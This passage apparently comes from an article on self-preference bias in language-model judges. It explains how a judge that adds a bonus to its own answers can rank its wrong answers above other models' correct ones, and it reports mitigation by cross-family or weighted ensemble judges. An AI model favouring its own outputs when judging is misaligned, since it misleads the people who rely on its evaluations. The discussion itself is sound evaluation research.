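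A bonus does matter when a system accepts or rejects answers one at a time, because it can lift wrong answers over the threshold. It also matters when the candidates come from several generators. If a judge adds 0.10 to the score of any answer it generated, its own wrong answer that would otherwise score 0.70 will get 0.80 and beat another model's correct answer at 0.75.

A developer can reduce both problems by using a judge from another family or by combining several judges. Koyama and colleagues combined selected models, weighting their scores to match human ratings, and report much less bias with no loss of performance. But models with different names may still share components or training data, which the team thinks may explain why some models favoured others in the same family. Molmo-7B-D, for example, uses a Qwen language model, so its judgments of Qwen's answers may not be fully independent.
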